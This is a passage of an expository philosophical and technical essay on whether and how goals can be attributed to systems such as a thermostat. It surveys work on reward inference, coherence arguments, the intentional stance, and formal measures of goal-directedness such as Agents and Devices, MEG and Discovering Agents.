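All three readings predict the same switching in any weather. The perverse reading does so because it negates both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner *p* as one that treats each reward *R* as its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Therefore, −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

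More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy and can predict everything it will do. If the agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments can determine everything about its reward function except little more than the scale and zero point. But this method fails when the agent's competence is also in doubt.

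When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. On this measure, the perverse reading is only two minus signs longer than the competent one, which is far too small a difference to decide between opposite goals.

The fixed-rule reading does even better, because it is about as short as any reading can be. In any reading, running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so the planner and reward together can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The fixed-rule reading adds little to the policy except a reward of zero. "On at 19.5, off at 20.5" is shorter than a description of a goal together with a planner that includes the fact that heaters warm rooms. Simplicity therefore favours the reading in which the thermostat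 wants nothing, and doesn't help decide whether it wants 20 °C or wants to avoid it.

One qualification is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading of human behaviour was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but leave "reasonable" partly to intuition. The other is that they argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a *human* is much more complex than the fixed-rule account. It would have to include how far an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, shifts the price people will pay for something, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Neither qualification solves the problem for the thermostat, because two minus signs add very little to a program's length in any ordinary language.

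An assistant trying to help would shut the window on a cold day if it accepted the competent reading, but open it if it accepted the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant can do when it knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever it does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

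### The assumptions that decide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that she cannot get these from the behaviour alone. We need several for the thermostat. If we assume that the device plans competently, we can rule out the perverse reading, but not a reward of zero, because even a perfect planner may do anything when it has nothing to gain. To rule out a reward of zero, we have to require that the observed behaviour do better than the alternatives by the standard of the supposed goal. To rule out Shah's reward of a point for each correct switch, we have to require that the goal concern the room and not the device's own movements.

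These assumptions can be wrong. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, it heats a hot room and leaves a cold one unheated. An observer who assumes the device is competent will conclude that it wants extreme temperatures. A repairer will say that it is a 20 °C thermostat with crossed wires, which attributes to it an ordinary goal that it acts against. She is surely right, because she knows what thermostats are for and can read the manual. But the device has a minimal preference for 20 °C only in the sense that someone meant it to have one, since its present behaviour, taken alone, reveals the opposite preference.

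Programs that infer human goals usually assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. This assumption works well for random mistakes but poorly for systematic ones, because if someone makes the same mistake every day, the program infers that they like the result.

Some randomness in an agent's behaviour can help an observer infer its preferences. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. They offer a solution for agents with *entropy regularization*, which roughly means that the agent gains something by varying its choices. Such an agent picks a slightly worse option almost as often as the best one and a terrible option hardly ever, so the frequencies of its choices indicate how strongly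 it prefers one option to another. A thermostat switches deterministically, so it has no such frequencies to measure.

People constantly make assumptions about each other's competence, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. It is much less clear that we can justifiably apply those assumptions to machines, since we developed them by dealing with other people.

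### Whether rationality supplies the missing assumption

An observer may not need to assume so much, at least about highly capable systems. If any agent that fails to maximise expected utility needlessly gives up things it wants, then capable agents will tend to maximise expected utility, whatever they want. Arguments of this kind are called *coherence arguments*.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to change it for pineapple. She then swaps the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a *money pump*. Her strategy is *dominated*,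 because keeping the first slice would have left her better off.

His other main example involves gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Yet most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. The person's preference for the certain million means that

*u*($1m) > 0.9 *u*($5m) + 0.1 *u*($0).

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 *u*($0) to each gives

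0.5 *u*($1m) + 0.5 *u*($0) > 0.45 *u*($5m) + 0.55 *u*($0),

so she ought to prefer the 50% chance of $1 million as well. This combination violates Independence, because the second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin toss in front. Yudkowsky turns it into a money pump with a switch. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss leaves her in the game, she is suddenly looking at a certain million against a 90% chance, and she pays another penny to switch back.

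Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he refers readers to the mathematical literature for the theorem itself. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them has the required content. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

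Thornley's main target is Completeness. If the woman with a preferential gap between the egg and the album owns the egg, she might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she has no strict preference against either trade. She would end up a dollar poorer, but her preferences don't force her to make both trades. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for Completeness and that, if she knows in advance what trades are coming, it never requires her to act against her preferences.

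The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms, replied in the discussion of Thornley's essay that the policy was not new and that he had criticised it in the book. By the time she is offered the second trade, she can no longer get the egg, so she has no reason to consider it when choosing between the options she still has. Thornley replied that this bears on what a rational agent ought to do, while he was disputing a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do. A system with a good memory may well follow the policy, whether or not it is rational to do so. This seems right as a point about prediction, and an observer who wants to know what a given machine prefers is also trying to predict what it will do.

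Other critics objected to the title, since some theorems do connect consistency with utility. Thornley replied that the label doesn't matter as long as nobody claims that a theorem proves something none of them proves. A more interesting objection was that the preferences of an agent following his policy would gradually come to look complete, since every refusal rules out more of its later options. He largely conceded this, but said it would happen only after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

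Both sides of the dispute about Completeness assume that the agent would rather keep its money, since a money pump harms only an agent with that preference. Yudkowsky notes that he is assuming this. For judging whether a system has preferences at all, this assumption matters more than the dispute. AI Impacts explains that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A thermostat can't be money-pumped because it owns nothing and never trades, so its immunity doesn't show whether its preferences are in order. If an agent paid a penny to go round in circles, its behaviour would not rule out the possibility that it simply likes doing so.

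One could answer that such tastes are unlikely in practice. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training might be one source of this pressure. Engineers who grade a system on its results will tend to train out any habit of wasting resources by going in circles. This is a good reason to expect a system trained this way to have orderly preferences over results, but it relies on knowing how the system came about and deciding which results count.

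### Which outcomes may count

A claim about a system's preferences can be shown false only if the observer defines the possible outcomes before she looks at its behaviour. She should define them as states of the system's surroundings, so that she can't count its own movements as outcomes it prefers. She should also define them broadly enough that the same ones can recur, because otherwise no two choices could conflict.

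A heater on a timer runs for ten minutes and then switches off for ten, whatever the weather. No strict ranking of temperatures fits its behaviour, because at both 16 °C and 24 °C it sometimes warms the room and sometimes lets it cool. The only ranking that fits is a flat one, which is equivalent to a zero reward. A utility function over whole histories, however, would fit the timer perfectly. The thermostat behaves like the timer only inside its one-degree band. Outside the band it heats whenever the room is too cold and never when it is too hot, and a single contrary case would have refuted the ranking.

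The outcomes can cover a period of time as well as a single moment. A boiler that waits at least five minutes between firings, to reduce wear on its parts, might have preferences about the number of firings per hour as well as the temperature. An observer can include that number if she decides to do so in advance and counts it the same way every time, but she may not add a new feature each time the boiler does something she didn't expect.

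A system can pass this test too easily. A heater that could switch itself off but never did would always fit the ranking "the warmer the better". Like the marble's supposed preference for being low, this ranking is consistent and could have been wrong, but it predicts only what we would expect from a heater whose switch was stuck on.

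## Comparing a goal explanation with a mechanical one

The jammed heater's supposed preference for warmth fits its behaviour but doesn't help predict it, so an evaluator should need more than a fit before accepting a goal. A *goal explanation* accounts for behaviour by what the system is trying to achieve. A *mechanical explanation* describes how inputs lead to outputs, without mentioning a goal. Every system has a mechanical explanation in principle, so a goal explanation is useful only if it predicts more, or predicts as much from a shorter description.

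### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. To predict what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium, though, we have to go back to physics. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as rational. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

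*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) recounts that Dennett's usual example in earlier work was a chess computer. Tracing the currents through the machine would be hopeless, but a decent player can predict many of its replies by asking which move would be good. The player has to assume very little about how the machine works inside. In another example, two robots, Ruth and Sally, both act like a woman named Mary, although only Ruth's program works the way Mary's mind does. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires.

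Dennett claims that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that having them involves nothing more. We are free to adopt the stance or not, but he insists that its success or failure is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict how his fingers will move as he dials. But countless other finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

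The stance needs a limit because it can seem to work for anything. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match. Explaining the jammed heater's behaviour by a love of warmth fails for the same reason.

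Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system, but only barely, calling it "as degenerate a case of intentional system" as could hold our attention for more than a moment. We might grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. He thinks even this is too generous, because the device has no concept of heat. Connected to different parts, the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines adding an eye to spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more natural to say that its internal states are about heat and about this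 room. He thinks there is no particular moment when those states become real beliefs.

The stance works for an ordinary thermostat, but an engineer loses nothing by doing without it, and Dennett himself calls it a "crutch" for people who aren't good with machines. The thermostat qualifies if the stance only has to succeed. But if the stance has to reveal a pattern that we would otherwise miss, it is hard to see what that pattern would be, because the thermostat has only one way to heat a room, while the stockbroker has countless ways to place an order.

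### The unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes this difference into a rule. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's movements by its wants, when chemistry could in principle explain each movement more deeply and precisely. His answer is that a goal explanation can unite behaviours that chemistry would explain separately. According to his *unity condition*, talk of wants and beliefs is legitimate only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks Dennett relies too much on two other answers: that we often don't know the chemistry, and that we are free to look at the animal however we like and need no justification.

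Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. The only things these cases share are that the animal can do something to get food (or, to allow for mistakes, thinks it can) and that its movements tend to get it. Nobody can describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this is why we are entitled to mention food in the explanation. The goal explanation also lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", without knowing which way it will run.

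The thermostat fails the unity condition because its two switching points account for everything it does. Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is a matter of degree, but suggests that thermostats don't meet it to any degree. This seems to explain better than Dennett's account why people resist saying that a thermostat has desires. A more elaborate heating system could meet the condition. Suppose it warms a cold room by firing the boiler, closing a vent or lowering the blinds, whichever is possible at the time, and does so in response to a thermometer, a complaint or a weather forecast. Any short description of all this has to mention keeping the room warm.

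It is hard to decide what counts as a single mechanism. An engineer with the elaborate system's program in front of her might say that the program is one mechanism and unites all of the system's behavior. To settle whether the goal unites more of it than the program does, she would need to measure both explanations on the same scale.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use probability as that scale. They start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. They calculate how probable the outputs would be if the system were a *device* following input-output rules, and how probable they would be if it were an *agent* pursuing a goal. Giving the two hypotheses equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule then says that

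probability of "agent" = agent likelihood ÷ (agent likelihood + device likelihood).

We can't derive predictions from "it has a goal" until we say which goal, or from "it follows a rule" until we say which rule. The likelihood of each explanation is therefore an average over many specific goals or rules, which statisticians call a *mixture*.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to whether the cell ahead is a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. This gives 24 contexts, and there are about 280 trillion tables that assign a move to every context. The device mixture also allows for some randomness in every context.

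The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves from every square. They assume the agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. If several moves are equally good, the model divides the probability among them. A reward of zero, which fits any behaviour, therefore predicts no better than a random guess, because it makes all moves equally good.

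They report the *negative log likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability an explanation gives to the record. Lower is better, and an explanation that scores 1 lower than another makes the record about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
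| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct route to a balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the mechanical explanation. Even the roundabout route looks like an agent's, because reaching that balloon at all takes many good moves.

In the wall-following case, the large gap between the scores shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that this impression fades once one sees the simple rule behind its path. They may be right, but the scores don't test this, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

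The random path shows a different weakness. Bayes' rule gives "device" a 92% probability from the path's scores, but only because the method has no third option. Neither explanation is good here, since giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns away to a different one. The device mixture scores 64.49 and the agent mixture 92.14, and lower is better, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals along the way, the agent mixture's score improves to 30.30, and the triangle looks like an agent.

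In theory, one could include every rule and every goal that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight, instead of choosing the possibilities by hand. But, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed-rule reading, a planner and a goal together already make up an input-output program, which limits how much better the goal explanation can score than the mechanical one. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. The penalty would not cover the time agents spend planning, though, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of each goal twice as one way to compensate, but do not explain why they chose two.

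### The thermostat's probability

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They don't calculate a probability for the thermostat, but one is easy to calculate from their formulas. Suppose an observer records ten readings below the band, all with the heater on, and ten above it, all with the heater off.

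For the device mixture, let *q* be the unknown probability that the heater is on when the room is cold. The probability of ten "on"s in a row is *q*¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of *q* from 0 to 1. The hot readings also give 1/11, so the device likelihood is (1/11)² = 1/121.

For the agent mixture, suppose there are three candidate goals: a room near 20 °C, a room as warm as possible and a room as cool as possible. Only the goal of 20 °C fits all twenty readings, and averaging (1 − ε)²⁰ over every error rate gives 1/21. The other two goals are right only half the time and add almost nothing. Since each goal has a weight of one third, the agent likelihood is about 1/63. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore

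(1/63) ÷ (1/63 + 1/121) ≈ 0.66.

The same twenty readings can give quite different answers:

| The observer's assumptions | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contexts, three goals | 1/121 | 1/63 | 0.66 |
| Two contexts, ten goals | 1/121 | 1/210 | 0.37 |
| Four contexts of five readings each, three goals | 1/1,296 | 1/63 | 0.95 |
| Two contexts with one shared error rate, three goals | 1/42 | 1/63 | 0.40 |

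In the second row, the observer has added seven goals that don't fit, such as holding the room at 10 °C or at 30 °C. The goal that does fit now has a weight of only one tenth, so considering more possible goals has made her less likely to conclude that the thermostat wants anything.

In the third row, she divides "cold" into slightly cold and very cold, and "hot" in the same way. Each context contributes a factor of 1/6 to the device likelihood, which falls to (1/6)⁴, while the goal covers all four contexts without a further penalty. The rise to 0.95 would be justified if the system responded differently to each context, because one goal would then predict four responses that a table has to list separately. This is Bennett's unity condition expressed in numbers. But the thermostat responds the same way in a slightly cold room as in a very cold one, so its 0.95 comes only from an unnecessarily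 long table.

The last row corrects an imbalance in the formulas, which estimate a separate error rate for each of a device's contexts but only one for an agent. If the device also has a single error rate, there are four possible tables for two contexts. The correct table gives 1/21, and so does its opposite, with an error rate near 1. The average over the four is 2/84, or 1/42, which makes "device" more probable than "agent". With separate error rates, a longer record of a hundred readings on each side of the band would raise the probability of "agent" from 0.66 to 0.94, although the thermostat had done nothing new. With a shared error rate, it would stay at 0.40.

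So the figure of 0.66 depends on the goals and rules compared as well as on the thermostat, and anyone who reports such a figure should also report those goals and rules. Some verdicts, such as the one on the triangle that went straight to a balloon, are much more robust. Assuming that none of the new goals fitted, the observer would need nearly 3,800 candidate goals instead of four before the device explanation did as well as the goal explanation.

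What makes the difference is varied behaviour, and the system need not plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, included a network that could play at a high level just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. As Orseau and colleagues point out, a mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. (To predict a move from that goal, of course, one also has to be good at Go.)

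### Short records and accidental success

A record can be too short to favour either explanation. After one cold reading and one hot one, the thermostat's probability of being an agent is 0.47, barely different from the observer's starting value of 0.5. In terms of compression, two on-or-off readings take two bits to write down, and no rule or goal is shorter than that. Twenty readings take twenty bits, which the goal of 20 °C reduces to about six and the two-context rule to about seven. An airbag inflates at most once, so the record of a single airbag could never provide much evidence for either explanation. The observer can often get more evidence by putting the system, or others like it, in new situations.

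Accidental success is a more serious problem. Suppose the jammed heater goes through the same twenty readings, ten cold and ten hot, and is on for all of them. The device likelihood is again 1/121. The goal of making the room as warm as possible fits every reading, so the agent likelihood is again about 1/63. The jammed heater therefore gets the same probability of being an agent as the thermostat, 0.66. The observer could avoid this by including the rule "always on" as a separate possibility, but only if she thinks of that rule. Compared with that rule alone, the goal has a probability of only 0.25.

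McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by a goal and an environment it supposedly believes it is in, and show that for any deterministic behaviour, some such pair makes that behaviour the only best policy. The jammed heater, for example, might be described as believing that switching off would make its goal permanently unreachable. The previous section ruled out a reward of zero by requiring a behaviour to do better than its alternatives. Every deterministic behaviour meets that requirement if the observer can invent the system's beliefs as well as its goal.

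McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, and McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge that its approach would have to overcome. One reply is that an invented goal that merely lists the system's actions is as long as the list, so it should get very little weight. This seems right, but it means that the result of the comparison depends mostly on the weights. McGregor and colleagues accept that their own framework provides no way to tell which of the many possible descriptions is better.

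### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, approach accidental success by asking how hard it would be to do equally well by chance. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG (entropy is a measure of randomness). To calculate it, one

1. picks the decisions to be explained and a utility function over outcomes;
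2. finds, for every level of success that is possible on that utility function, the most random policy that achieves it;
3. chooses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour;
4. subtracts the score of a guesser who considers all actions equally likely.

Using the most random policy at each level minimizes the assumptions about how the system pursues its goal. For a single decision, these policies make an action's probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and the choice gets closer to optimal as β increases.

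In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictive model of this mouse does the same. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so short records limit this measure too.

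MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, which is appropriate because the scale is arbitrary, and that a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. For the goal of keeping a room near 20 °C, the thermostat scores the maximum of 0.69 at each reading outside the band, or 13.9 across the twenty such readings. The jammed heater does what that goal requires only half the time and scores about zero. This is a clear improvement on the earlier comparison, in which both devices scored 0.66.

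But the improvement depends on naming the goal in advance. MacDermott and colleagues also allow the observer to search for the utility function with the highest score, in which case the jammed heater gets 13.9 for "as warm as possible". The measure also doesn't distinguish a mouse that always finds the cheese from one that always avoids it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. The researchers note that making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance could fix this.

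They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the system has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They made the task easier by increasing the number of squares that counted as the goal, and measured an optimal policy for each version:

| Goal squares | MEG for the task's own reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
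|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the task's own reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because when more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The other score stays high because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted. (It should never be the lower of the two, but the search can miss the best utility function, which is presumably what happened in the first row.)

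MEG, the measure used by MacDermott and colleagues, compares the goal with random guessing, not with a mechanical rule. The thermostat can therefore get a perfect score even though a two-line rule also predicts its behaviour perfectly. Bennett's sea creature would also get a perfect score for obtaining food if the chemical were a reliable sign of food. MEG can show that a behaviour is too successful to be luck, but to learn whether a goal explains it better than a rule does, we still need a comparison like the one in *Agents and Devices*.

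The measure is also poor at separating means from ends. If the thermostat affects the occupants' comfort only through the room's temperature, then another of the paper's theorems implies that it is at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards the comfort, so no score could show that it was heating the room for the occupants' sake.

### Later work on the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the maze without the cheese. No strategy is then better than any other, so the mouse scores zero for goal-directedness however hard it searches. Much the same problem arose with the salmon whose stream had dried up. This seems to be another shortage of evidence, since an experimenter could put cheese in the maze and watch again. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

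Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Each possibility is a different utility function, and in a simple maze they all predict the same run. They add that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim is surely right, but Dennett would say that it concedes what matters, because how well a model predicts is not up to us, even though we choose the model.

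A system can also score low because it is incapable, rather than because it lacks the goal. In 2025 Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, and other colleagues proposed first estimating what a system can do, then how far it uses that ability for the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models this measure differed from plain performance.

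In their own experiments, a language model had to find its way through small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. *Agents and Devices* treats all wrong moves as equally likely, and MEG treats costly ones as less likely, but neither predicts that mistakes will cluster around a key. Observers could call this a second goal or a habit left over from training on stories and games in which keys matter. How well either description predicts the model's moves in these mazes won't settle which is right.

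Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether the way a system's internal state changes is consistent with its having beliefs and acting well on them, instead of comparing predictions. That requires a model of the system's insides. MacDermott and colleagues point out a further limit for an observer who has only behaviour. MEG covers only the situations a system normally meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that a real goal might still predict behaviour after someone changes the environment, while a spurious one would not, but they leave that test to future work.

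## Testing whether the system would act differently if its actions had other effects

A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size, and the water would have run past it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price.

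"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Unlike the comparison of goals with rules, this test doesn't need a long or varied record of behavior, because even a policy for a single on-or-off choice can change. But the observer has to intervene rather than just watch.

### Mechanisms as variables

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

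A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. Here one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have the same graph, so these arrows can't show whether the cheese had anything to do with the choice.

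Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for its success is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. Arrows can also connect mechanisms. A real mouse would choose differently if the ice or the cheese were different, so arrows run from the first two mechanisms to its policy, whereas the clockwork mouse has no such arrows.

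The mouse can adapt only to changes it has a chance to learn about. Suppose it has run the course many times and settled on going right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single run, the mouse will still go right, which shows only that it didn't know the cheese had moved. This kind of change is a *post-policy* intervention. Revealing an agent requires a *pre-policy* intervention, in which the experimenter changes the odds for every run, waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled again, and then records what it does.

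### The mouse's odds

Let *p* be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The second term is the chance that it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there. If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Other values of *p* and *q* give the following results:

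| Ends up where it chose (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Going right | Going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

When *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the better choice changes from right to left, and an agent changes its policy to match. But the clockwork mouse keeps going right and now finds the cheese only 30% of the time.

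The experimenter has to choose a change that reverses which direction is better. Going right beats going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so the better choice reverses only if exactly one of *p* and *q* crosses one half. If she lowers *q* to 0.6, even a mouse that cares only about cheese will behave as before, and she might wrongly conclude that its behavior doesn't depend on the effects of its actions.

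### From experiments to a graph of decisions and goals

The mouse's goal was obvious from the start. To find decisions and goals in a system that nobody has labelled, *Discovering Agents* gives a procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the variables, and make sure that it is clear how to measure and change each one and its mechanism.
2. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other responds, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
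3. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut the first mechanism's variable off from everything it affects. Check whether the second mechanism still responds.
4. Restore those effects, cut the second mechanism's variable off from everything it affects, and check whether the response disappears.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a goal and the variable at its end a decision. Goals and decisions that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

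The check in step 3 separates ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese is an end, because it has no further effects in this graph to cut, and the mouse's policy still responds to where the cheese tends to be. The check in step 4 confirms that the mouse responds because of what its choice can achieve. If its choice had no effect on where it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to anything.

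Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a content recommender that might push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Earlier work had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. But if engineers build that model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and so the system's policy. By this test, the system is then influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

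*Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure labels everything correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best available policy in every situation and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. Real mice and laboratories do not meet these assumptions. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions if the goal matters enough to shape the system's policy, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions. The abstract of the journal version, reproduced in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

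### Rewiring the heater

Suppose someone rewires our thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. On a 30 °C day, the machine could now hold the room at 20 °C if the thermostat switched it on when the room was hot and off when it was cold. But the thermostat does the opposite, so the machine stays off and the room stays at 30 °C. In winter, the thermostat switches the machine on when the room drops to 19.5 °C and never switches it off, because the room never gets back up to 20.5 °C. If it is 5 °C outside and the machine removes heat as fast as the old heater supplied it, the room will head towards −20 °C.

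Waiting a month makes no difference, because the thermostat keeps no record of what happened the last time it switched the machine on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

Opening a window also weakens the heater's effect on the room. But heating is still the right response to a cold room, so the thermostat's rule still works. In this respect, opening the window is like lowering *q* to 0.6.

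If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, though, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its *creation process* does count as an agent. The verdict depends on whether the rewiring takes place before the design is final, which makes it a pre-policy intervention, or after the thermostat is on the wall, which makes it a post-policy one. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by reinforcement. Training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, but a policy frozen after training no longer adapts to such changes.

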